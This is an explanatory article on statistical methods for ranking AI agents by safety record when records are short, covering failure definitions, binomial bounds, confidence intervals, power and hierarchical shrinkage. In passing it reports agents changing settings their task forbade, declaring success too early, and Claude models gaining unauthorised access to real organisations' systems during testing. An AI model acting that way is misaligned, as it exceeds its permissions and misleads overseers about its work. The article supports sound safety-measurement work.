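# Ranking AI Agents by Safety Record When Most Have Few Observed Interactions

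## Why agents' safety records are hard to compare

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. It might run code, issue refunds, edit files or drive a car, using the tools and controls its operator has connected to it. Agents sometimes do harm or break rules, and buyers, insurers and regulators want to know which ones do so least. The usual evidence is a safety record, which compares the number of failures with the number of opportunities to fail. Ranking agents by these records is hard because most records cover only a handful of cases, and the tasks and the judges differ from one agent to the next.

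Five invented examples show why agents' safety records are hard to compare. Each agent serves customers at a different company, and a failure is a session in which the agent broke one of that company's written rules.

| Agent | Failures | Sessions | Observed share | Crude rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 0% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| C | 2 | 150 | 1.3% | 2 |
| D | 9 | 600 | 1.5% | 3 |
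| E | 120 | 6,000 | 2.0% | 4 |

The crude order is A, C, D, E, B. The two shortest records rank first and last, largely because they contain so few sessions. With 12 sessions, A's observed share can only be 0%, 8.3%, 16.7% and so on, so A had to rank either ahead of C, D and E or behind all three. The same is true of B, whose lowest possible share above zero is 10%. One broken rule in A's 12 sessions would have dropped it from first to fourth, and without its single failure B would have tied with A for first. Adding or removing one failure would leave E in fourth.

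### Settling what to count

An agent's failure rate is the long-run share of its interactions that are failures, and the observed share is only an estimate of it. An interaction is one opportunity to fail, and exposure is the number of interactions (or miles, for a driverless car) over which failures are counted. Someone has to define what counts as a failure, an interaction and exposure before anyone can calculate a rate.

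It is hard to define what counts as the agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, lists four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment where it runs. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark, similarly treats the system under test as a model, harness and environment together. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), which covered 14 combinations of model and harness, switching harnesses changed the share of successful attacks on the same model more than fourfold. It also changed the safety ranking, with the model GLM-5.2 doing best on the Nanobot harness and MiniMax M3 doing best on OpenClaw and Hermes. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that the choice of harness matters more for stronger models. It is harder to tell which part of a harness is responsible. *Safety Under Scaffolding*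 (2026) tested six models in three harnesses, but each harness had its own prompts, so the effect of the prompts can't be separated from that of the rest of the harness.

A ranking of models cannot replace a ranking of agents, because an agent also includes the surrounding software, permissions and instructions. A ranking of agents should cover all of these together with the model. A deployment is one agent in one setting, such as a company's refund desk.

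If every change of model, software, permissions or instructions makes a new agent, long records split into short ones. Suppose E's 6,000 sessions are divided equally among 20 versions. The current version then has only 300 sessions, and E loses most of its advantage over C in length of record. Anyone who pools the versions assumes that the changes between them did not affect safety. That assumption is probably reasonable for a corrected spelling in the instructions, but it is not reasonable for new permission to issue refunds without approval.

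A failure needs a written definition too, and reasonable definitions give very different numbers. *Incident-Arena* (2026) set agents to repair faulty computer services in 3,000 trials, and they failed 1,948 (65%). In most of these failures, the agent ran out of time, declared success too early, or made a repair that did not last. In 448 trials, about 15%, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, which is closer to what people mean by a safety failure. The two counts may rank agents differently.

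*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instructs graders to describe observable behaviour ("modified the wrong file") and judge it against what the user requested at that point in the session. It also tells them to exclude obstacles, such as a missing permission, that the agent met and reported. This exclusion matters just as much, because without it a grader would blame the agent for its operator's settings.

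Agents' failures also differ in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates how often an agent breaks rules from how bad the results are. A language model reads each run and weights its worst violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight of the violations. If C's two failures were both high-severity and D's nine were all low-severity, C's product would be 1.3% and D's 0.4%, and D would move ahead of C. The paper leaves even this severity-weighted score out of its overall reliability figure, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

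### Sessions, tool calls and occupied beds

The choice of what counts as one interaction can change a failure rate by more than any real difference between agents. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) examined 153 sessions from a workshop where data curators used a coding agent. It found at least one type of failure in 75 of them, or 49%. The same sessions contained 5,816 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a search or a command), about 38 per session. If each failing session had contained exactly one bad call, the failure rate per call would have been 1.3%.

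Changing the unit of measurement can also reverse a ranking. Suppose C answers simple queries with 5 tool calls per session, D works through long ones with 40, and each failed session contains one bad call. C then has 2 bad calls in 750, or 2.7 per thousand, and D has 9 in 24,000, or about 0.4 per thousand. D is therefore safer per call, even though C is safer per session.

Whether sessions or calls are the better unit depends on the purpose. A company that answers to customers will usually care about sessions, since a customer suffers one bad outcome however many calls went into it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores agents this way, counting each episode at most once in a given measure. Errors in single calls can also be a poor guide to outcomes. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found comparable error rates in successful and failed tasks, because agents generally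 recovered from a bad call.

The holder of the data often cannot choose the unit of analysis. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, but could analyse its customers' agents only one tool call at a time. A sample of individual tool calls over-represents deployments that make many calls.

Rare, serious events raise the same problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against one organisation. The rate is 1 in 47,002 by incident and 1 in 23,501 by run. The OECD's incident monitor covers all three incidents in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security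 During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

*100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) recounts how hospital statisticians quarrelled in the 1860s over what to divide deaths by. Florence Nightingale had published a mortality figure of 90.84% for 24 London hospitals, which the statistician William Farr had calculated by dividing a year's deaths by the number of patients in the wards on a single day. Dividing by all the patients treated that year gives about 10%. One surgeon pointed out that Farr's method gave one hospital a death rate of 130%. Farr's defence was that a rate per patient ignores time, and patients stayed an average of 39 days at one London hospital but 27 at two in Dublin. Long sessions likewise give an agent more chances to fail, which is the best argument for counting calls.

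### Few observations, unlike tasks, unlike detection

Even with agreed definitions, three difficulties remain. One is that the records are short. Cardiovascular Business, in *ACC*, reported a talk by the statistician Sharon-Lise Normand on 5,000 hospitals that treated 400,000 heart-failure patients, 12% of whom died. A quarter of the hospitals had very few such patients. A hospital with five patients and a true death rate of 12% will see no deaths slightly more than half the time (0.88 to the fifth power is 0.53). Many agents have the same problem, since those in public registries often have only a few ratings.

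Published rankings already depend on differences of this size. Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents by how well they followed the rules with simulated airline customers. Its accuracy figures are consistent with 130 runs per agent, or 26 tasks run five times each. If so, the leader, with 99% compliance, broke a rule in one run, and the runner-up, with 98%, did so in two or three.

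The second difficulty is that agents do different work. An agent's or hospital's case mix is the blend of easy and risky cases it faces. In Nightingale's day, many provincial hospitals refused patients with fevers or tuberculosis while the London ones took everyone, and a critic complained of comparing city mechanics with farm labourers who had come in "probably for rheumatism and sore legs". Agents' work varies at least as much as hospitals' patients did. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, nearly half came from software engineering, and only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If agent A told customers the opening hours and agent B settled disputed refunds, differences between their safety records would mostly reflect the difference in their jobs.

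The third reason is that operators differ in how many failures they detect. Anthropic found its three incidents only by going back through old logs, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. An operator who reads every log will find more failures than one who waits for complaints, so the more careful operator's agent will look worse. Hospital records also missed deaths. Some hospitals left out patients who died within 24 hours of admission, and Nightingale complained that others discharged hopeless cases to die elsewhere. Graders can also record failures that did not happen. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test behind the Princeton ranking. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, safety scores improved for almost every agent.

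Longer records help only with the first difficulty. E's observed share is precise because it comes from 6,000 sessions, but it would be just as precise if E had unusually easy customers or an inattentive operator.

### What the ranking is for

People want rankings for different decisions, and the decisions call for different statistics.

A buyer choosing one agent needs to know which candidate is likely to do best on the buyer's own tasks, and how bad a wrong choice would be. The order of the other candidates doesn't matter. Sometimes a threshold is more useful than a ranking. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper* that companies set minimum levels of reliability before they deploy an agent, and they think that high-stakes work without supervision needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. If a buyer applied the same standard to rule-breaking, E would clearly miss it, and A's 12 sessions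 without a violation would be too few to show whether A meets it.

When a regulator is trying to find the worst agent, a false accusation does harm too. B ranks last because of one bad session. The regulator needs the probability that B's failure rate exceeds some stated limit, which may be modest even for the agent ranked last. A regulator who cares about total harm should look at E, which ranks fourth but accounts for 120 of the 132 failures in the table.

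To set a price, an insurer needs an expected loss rather than a ranking. The expected loss is the failure rate times the cost of a failure times the number of interactions covered. The insurer cannot use A's observed failure rate of zero, because that would make the expected loss zero too. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reported a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead insurers to underwrite and price differently. Insurers have little data for doing so. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) described a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which the companies that deploy AI barely appear.

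An inspector deciding where to investigate can act on weaker evidence, because the investigation will supply more. The inspector could read all ten of B's logs in an afternoon and find out whether the failure was a fluke or was caused by a faulty instruction. For this purpose, wrongly flagging a few safe agents does less damage than missing an unsafe one.

### How far hospitals are a guide

Hospitals and surgeons are the best-documented precedent for ranking AI agents by safety record. They differ in how many patients they treat and how sick those patients are, and public bodies in the United States have published their death rates since the 1980s, in some states down to the individual surgeon. Researchers have therefore been able to study both the statistics and the effects of publishing them. The methods disagree even though a death is easier to recognise than a broken rule. *Variability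 in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf, Iezzoni and colleagues, 2010) compared the results of four vendors given identical data on 2.5 million discharges in Massachusetts. Of 28 hospitals with higher-than-expected mortality by one method, 12 had lower-than-expected mortality by at least one other.

Unlike a surgeon, who works in one operating theatre at a time, an agent can run as identical copies at a thousand companies at once. A short record at one company may therefore be part of a longer one, which operators could assemble if they were willing to share their data. Copies also share flaws. The four runs that attacked the same organisation in Anthropic's review had all started from the same test scenario, so they are weaker evidence about an agent's general failure rate than four unrelated failures would be.

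Agents can be given the same task many times, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient under the same conditions. *Incident-Arena* ran each of its 20 tasks 150 times across the agents it tested. Testing can therefore add to the record of an agent with only 12 sessions in use, provided that the tests resemble the work. But an agent can change overnight under the same name, while hospitals change slowly. Claude Code changed this way in the spring of 2026, when changes to its settings, software and instructions made it worse at coding, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

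## What a short record shows about one agent

Agent A has completed 12 sessions without breaking a rule. Working out which failure rates could plausibly have produced that record takes a model of how failures arise. The usual one is the binomial model, which treats each interaction as the toss of a biased coin. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n interactions, the probability of exactly k failures is

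P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The last two terms give the probability of one particular sequence containing k failures, and the term in square brackets is the number of such sequences. With no failures, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of sessions would therefore have a 78% chance of completing 12 sessions without a failure, and an agent that breaks one in 10% of sessions would have a 28% chance.

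The model assumes that interactions are independent, so one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the failure rate is constant. Tasks can still differ in difficulty, as long as each interaction is a fresh random draw from the same mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on a task that makes up three-quarters of its work and 80% of the time on the rest, so its overall success rate is 35%. Repeating the same few tasks instead of drawing new ones measures the agent's rate on those tasks more precisely but adds nothing about the tasks left out.

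### How agents break the assumptions

A single fault can cause many failures at once. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. One of its evaluations later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. An earlier bug deleted the model's previous reasoning on every turn after a session had sat idle for over an hour, so mistakes accumulated in the same sessions.

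Faults like these also make the failure rate change over time. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) described an update that fed outdated instructions to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for 16 hours. A sample of replies from only those hours would have greatly overstated Grok's long-run failure rate, and a sample from the day before would have missed the problem. InfoQ (2025) reported a less visible change, in which three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers over several weeks and users at first mistook the effects for normal variation.

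Researchers who study driverless cars face the same difficulty, because manufacturers update the cars while testing them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) accepts a constant rate as a first approximation for a finished car in unchanging conditions. It uses separate rates before and after a major update or a move to another country.

Ignoring dependence can greatly understate the uncertainty in a score. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a language model sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of its score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the ten-template case, 95% intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time.

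The standard correction divides the number of interactions by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of interactions in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. The result is the number of independent interactions that would be about as informative. Suppose that A's 12 sessions came from three customers with four sessions each, and that ρ was 0.5. The design effect would be 2.5, and the 12 sessions would be about as informative as five independent ones. ρ depends heavily on the type of work. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for variants of a maths template but only about 0.03 for coding tasks from the same software project.

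Attacks on an agent can depend on one another even more. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run only one trial.

### The bound after zero failures

If the two assumptions hold, a clean record sets an upper limit on the failure rate. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of just 5%:

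(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For A, with n = 12, the bound is 22%. If A broke a rule in 22% of sessions, it would still have a 5% chance of the clean record that puts it first in the crude ranking.

The bound is easier to calculate for longer records. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. For A, the rule gives 25%, which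 is slightly too high because n is only 12.

The formula can also be solved for the number of clean interactions needed to show that a rate is below a given limit. It takes 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The strictest standard that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested for unsupervised high-stakes work is 99.999%, which means a limit of 0.001% and would take 299,572.

Each failure raises the number of test runs needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculated that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, one failure raises the number from 299 to 473.

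As Zhao and colleagues explain, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that A's rate is below 22%. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, an assumption about which failure rates were plausible before A's record began.

The upper bound is also not a best guess. Ranking agents by their upper bounds would put A behind C, whose bound is 4.1%, only because A has a shorter record. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three to compare options, and notes that combining several such bounds gives a more pessimistic result than the 5% level suggests.

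The guarantee also depends on fixing the number of interactions in advance. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of 299 clean interactions in a row. An operator who restarts the count after every failure will eventually see such a run. If the operator instead changes the agent after each failure but the failure rate stays at 1%, the chance that at least one of the first 20 versions passes is 64%.

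Developers who want to keep testing until they are satisfied need a bound that stays valid however often they check it and whenever they stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives such a bound on the chance that the next session will produce a new kind of failure, on the reasoning that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they have already seen.

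### Three ways to calculate an interval

Once a record contains failures, it is more useful to give a range with both a lower and an upper end. A 95% interval comes from a method meant to capture the true rate 95% of the time. The version in most textbooks takes the observed share, s, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution. A had no failures in 12 sessions, so its sample standard deviation, s, is zero. The standard error is then also zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that 12 clean sessions prove A never fails.

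The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error at each candidate rate p instead of at the observed share s. It includes every p that satisfies |s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For A, that means every rate up to 3.84/15.84, or 24%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial formula directly. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a result at least as low as the observed one, or the probability of one at least as high, is below 2.5%.

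| Method | A (0 of 12) | B (1 of 10) | E (120 of 6,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 24.2% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 1.7% to 2.4% |
| Exact | 0% to 26.5% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.7% to 2.4% |

The exact limit for A is higher here than the 22% above because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end. The choice of method hardly matters with 6,000 sessions, but with ten or twelve, the normal approximation gives one interval with zero width and another that includes negative failure rates. The other two methods both give mostly overlapping intervals for A and B, which are first and last in the crude ranking.

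Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that AI researchers should drop the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did worse. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones with a flat prior, and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. Although the normal approximation may be fine for large samples, they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse there, so researchers don't have to decide when a sample is large enough.

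The shortfall of 2.5 points comes from simulated scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, but safety failures are usually rare, and the shortfall can be larger when they are. For an agent with a true failure rate of 2% and a record of 100 interactions, the binomial formula gives coverage of about 87% for the normal interval, 95% for Wilson and 98% for the exact one. Most of the normal interval's shortfall comes from the 13% of such records that contain no failures, for which the interval is always 0% to 0%. Wilson is the better default for describing an agent, but a regulator who needs a guaranteed limit has reason to accept the wider exact interval.

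### Failing to find a problem

Suppose that a regulator sets a standard of 1% and wants to catch agents that fail 2% of the time. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a problem of a given size. If the regulator accepts a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an agent that just meets the standard, and wants 80% power, the usual formula gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

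In 790 interactions, an agent at the standard would fail about 8 times on average, and an agent with a 2% failure rate about 16 times. Flagging every agent with 13 or more failures would catch roughly 80% of the agents with a 2% failure rate. It would also wrongly flag about 6% of the agents at the standard, slightly over the target because the cutoff must be a whole number.

Shorter records have much less statistical power. With C's 150 sessions, the regulator would need to see five failures before flagging the agent, and an agent that fails in 2% of sessions would have that many only 18% of the time.

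This kind of test flags only E of the five agents, because its 120 failures are twice the 60 expected at the standard. D has nine failures where six are expected, but chance alone could easily explain the difference. B's single failure in ten sessions is not enough to flag it either. The other four agents are therefore "not shown to be worse" than the 1% standard.

If the regulator instead required each agent to show that its rate was below 1%, all five would fail, because their one-sided upper bounds are 22%, 39%, 4.1%, 2.6% and 2.3%. So "not shown to be worse" does not mean "shown to be safe", and a rule that treats them as the same rewards short records. An operator could stay unflagged indefinitely by releasing a new version whenever the old one had built up a few hundred sessions. But the stricter rule would keep out every new agent until someone had paid for at least 299 clean tests.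 A regulator could also decline to rate agents with fewer than a minimum number of interactions, much as some health bodies set minimum caseloads for surgery.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) shows how inconclusive a small test can be. It compared agents on 15 tasks to check that a new method of enforcing rules did not lower their average score by more than 0.10. Four of the six versions failed the check only because their intervals were wider than that margin. Two versions with the same configuration of Claude Haiku changed the score by −0.133 and +0.133.

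Comparing two agents is harder than checking one against a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate takes about 3,679 prompts per model. Among eight widely used safety test suites, the largest had 2,100 prompts and a 59% chance of detecting that difference. Seven of the eight were long enough for a result with no harms to show that a single model's rate was below 1%. Many tests that can support a claim about one agent are therefore too short to rank two similar ones.

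### What lesser failures can add

Serious failures matter most, but they are rarer than minor ones, so data on them is scarcest. Suppose that 3 of E's 120 failures cost a customer money. The exact interval for E's rate of costly failures runs from 0.01% to 0.15%, a fifteenfold range, even though E has by far the longest record. If none of D's nine failures was costly, its upper bound is about 0.5%, and we can tell little from this about whether D is less prone to costly failures than E.

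Minor failures can help estimate the rate of serious ones if the ratio between them is steady. In E's record, one failure in 40 (2.5%) was serious. If the same ratio held for D, its rate of serious failures would be 1.5% divided by 40, or about 0.04%, against 0.05% for E. These absolute figures are very uncertain because the ratio rests on only three events, and its 95% interval runs from 0.5% to 7%. The comparison between D and E is less uncertain, because a ratio that is the same for both cancels out.

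Road safety researchers have reached a similar view of near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) calls near-miss measures reliable for ranking severity but unreliable for measuring absolute risk, because many close calls between cars end safely. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), which tests hard braking as an indicator of crash risk, cites two conditions for using near-crashes as a stand-in for crashes: the two should have similar causes, and they should rise and fall together.

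Agents' minor failures may not meet these conditions. If D mostly forgot to greet customers and E mostly issued mistaken refunds, it would be wrong to apply E's ratio to D. Reducing minor failures may also do nothing to reduce serious ones. D's operator could halve its minor failures by reminding it to greet customers, without changing how it handles refunds. Safeguards can even reverse the relationship, because an agent whose payment system blocks unauthorised refunds will log more near misses than one without such a block, but lose less money.

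Zhao and colleagues make a related objection to counting disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. They consider the trend in these counts useful for planning but unsuitable as direct support for a safety claim. Disengagements could fall simply because drivers became slower to intervene.

Near misses are still worth collecting because they reveal faults. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them, and use the reports to update their tests and instructions. An operator whose ranking fell with every report would have a reason to discourage reporting.

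Testers can also learn more from each test by recording how close the agent came to failing. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so even a prompt that has only produced safe answers has some probability of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated that probability for each prompt, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the worst prompt likely to turn up in a much larger set. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the paper's tests of the worst prompt, 34% of the forecasts were too low. The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which an operator with a new kind of customer can't count on.

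To find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, testers can also start it at several milestones along the way and see whether it reaches the next one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four milestones and ten unsuccessful attempts at each. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, those 40 results show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, and the test does not check this.

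## Hierarchical models: estimating one agent's rate with help from the others

Taken alone, A's 12 clean sessions are compatible with any failure rate up to about 22%. But if hundreds of similar agents had rates near 2%, few people would believe that A's was 22%. A hierarchical model uses this kind of knowledge by treating each agent's failure rate as a draw from a distribution shared by all the agents, and combining that distribution with the agent's own record.

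### Combining a prior with a record

The distribution for all the agents serves as the prior. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. Its density at a rate p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a/(a + b). Suppose that experience with many customer-service agents supports a Beta(2, 98) prior. The mean is then 2%, and 95% of agents have rates between about 0.2% and 5.5%.

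Bayes' theorem gives the distribution after the record is known, the posterior. It is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the record. In the binomial model, the probability of k failures in n sessions is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), so the product is

p^(a + k − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with the failures added to a and the clean sessions added to b. Its mean serves as the estimate:

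(k + a)/(n + a + b) = (k + 2)/(n + 100)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding 100 imaginary sessions, two of them failures, to every agent's record. The estimate is a weighted average of the agent's observed failure rate and the prior mean of 2%, with weight n/(n + 100) on the observed rate.

| Agent | Observed share | Weight on own record | Estimate | 95% credible interval | Crude rank | New rank |
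|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 11% | 1.79% | 0.2% to 4.9% | 1 | 3 |
| B | 10% | 9% | 2.73% | 0.6% to 6.5% | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1.3% | 60% | 1.60% | 0.4% to 3.5% | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1.5% | 86% | 1.57% | 0.8% to 2.6% | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2.0% | 98% | 2.00% | 1.7% to 2.4% | 4 | 4 |

Statisticians call this pull towards the group average shrinkage. It moves A from first to third, lowers B's estimate from 10% to under 3%, and leaves E's unchanged. D now ranks first, but it is only 0.03 percentage points ahead of C, and C's interval contains all of D's. The upper end of A's interval is 4.9%, compared with 26.5% for the exact interval calculated from A's record alone. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the prior, so it is reliable only if the prior is.

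The regulator's question can also be answered directly from the posterior. The probability that the failure rate exceeds 5% is about 9% for B and about 2% for A. Ash, Fienberg and colleagues (2012) recommended this kind of calculation in *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance*, a report commissioned by Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people. Congress had told Medicare to penalise any hospital whose readmissions exceeded the expected number. A hospital with 11 readmissions where 10 were expected faced the same penalty as one with 110 where 100 were expected, although the evidence against the second is stronger. Ash and colleagues proposed basing penalties on the probability that a hospital's true ratio of actual to expected readmissions is above one.

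### Estimating the prior from many agents

An analyst with records from enough agents can estimate the prior instead of assuming it. Observed shares vary between agents partly because their true rates differ and partly by chance. The analyst can use the binomial model to calculate how much variation chance should produce, and attribute the rest to differences in true rates.

Suppose that a registry holds 200 agents with 100 sessions each, and that their observed shares have a mean of 2% and a variance of 0.000388. Chance should account for about 0.000194 of this, which leaves 0.000194 for the variance of the true rates. A beta distribution with mean m has variance m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so

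a + b = (0.02 × 0.98)/0.000194 − 1 ≈ 100

With a mean of 2%, that gives Beta(2, 98).

The method works badly with few agents. Maximum likelihood picks the a and b that make the observed records most probable. For the five agents here, it estimates no variation in their underlying rates, so it would give every agent, including A and B, the pooled rate of 1.9%. Chance could explain the differences between the five records, but that is weak evidence that the agents are equally safe.

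Longer records would not fix this. Even if someone knew the exact failure rates of five agents, and rates were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among all agents would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the sample value. The prior's weight depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it would be uncertain by a factor of about 23, which is more than enough to change the ranking. With the prior mean held at 2%, A ranks first if the prior's weight is below about 32 sessions and third if it is above about 39.

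Analysts can account for this uncertainty by putting priors on a and b and averaging over the plausible values, which makes the intervals suitably wider. With five agents, though, the result depends heavily on those priors, so the analyst is again assuming much of it.

### Lower total error, at some agents' expense

Actuaries and statisticians developed shrinkage independently. Insurers had long had customers with too few claims to set a price from, and in 1970 the Swiss actuaries Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published what became the standard formula. It gives a customer's own record a "credibility" weight of n/(n + K), where K is the chance variance of a single observation divided by the variance of true rates between customers. For the beta-binomial model, K equals a + b, so the weights in the table above are credibility weights. The same formula can be applied to driverless fleets by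 counting miles instead of sessions. Ash and colleagues report that such models have long been used successfully in car insurance, where companies divide drivers by age, gender, marital status and region into groups, many of which have very few accidents.

*Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) traces the idea to Charles Stein, who surprised statisticians in 1955 by showing that using each sample's own mean is never the best way to estimate three or more averages. Shrinking the sample means towards any fixed point by the right amount gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris used 18 baseball players' first 45 turns at bat to predict their averages for the rest of the season, and shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two-thirds.

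For agents whose rates follow the prior, shrinkage divides the average squared error by (n + 100)/n, where n is the agent's number of observed sessions. This reduces the error by a factor of 9.3 for agents with 12 sessions, but by less than 2% for agents with 6,000.

The gain is an average over agents, and an unusual agent can lose by it. If w is the weight on an agent's own record and p its true rate, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

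w² × p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × (p − 0.02)²

The first term comes from chance, and shrinkage reduces it. The second is a bias that shrinkage introduces, and it grows with the agent's distance from the average. For an agent with 12 sessions, shrinkage lowers the total error as long as the true rate lies between about 0.3% and 13%. If the agent instead breaks a rule in 20% of its sessions, shrinkage raises the typical error of its estimate from 12 percentage points to 16, and the estimate averages only 3.9%. A regulator would most want to find an agent like this, but shrinkage makes it look only somewhat worse than normal.

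### Models, software, operators and tasks

A single group average ignores a great deal that people know about an agent. Two agents may share an underlying model, and one operator may run dozens of agents under the same rules. An analyst can add these facts as further levels:

logit(p) = overall average + model effect + software effect + operator effect + task effect + agent's own effect

Modelling the logit of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps every estimate of p between 0 and 1. Each effect comes from a distribution centred on zero, and the data determine its width. If operators differ little, their effects shrink almost to zero, and an agent's estimate depends little on its operator's other agents.

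Suppose that agents built on A's underlying model break rules in 1% of sessions on average, and that this average again counts as 100 sessions. A's estimate becomes 1/112, or 0.9%. A returns to first place, this time almost entirely because of other agents' records rather than its own 12 sessions.

Extra levels require records from which each level's effect can be separated. If every operator used only one underlying model, nobody could tell a careless operator from an unsafe model. Some levels also have few members. There may be thousands of agents but only a dozen or so widely used underlying models, so estimates of how much models differ have the same problem as a prior based on five agents.

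Adding up separate effects also assumes that if one model is safer than another in one setting, it is safer in all of them. *HarnessRisk* found that the safest model changed with the surrounding software. An interaction term, which gives each combination of model and software its own effect, can allow for that. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2015) did something similar for hospitals. It let the effect of a patient's age depend on how many heart attacks the hospital treated, so the best hospital for a 68-year-old might not be the best for a 90-year-old.

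### When agents are not interchangeable

All these models assume that the agents are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst who has not seen their records has no reason to expect any one of them to be safer than another. Swapping the agents' names would therefore leave the prior unchanged. Exchangeable agents can still differ greatly in safety, as long as nobody knows in advance which ones are worse.

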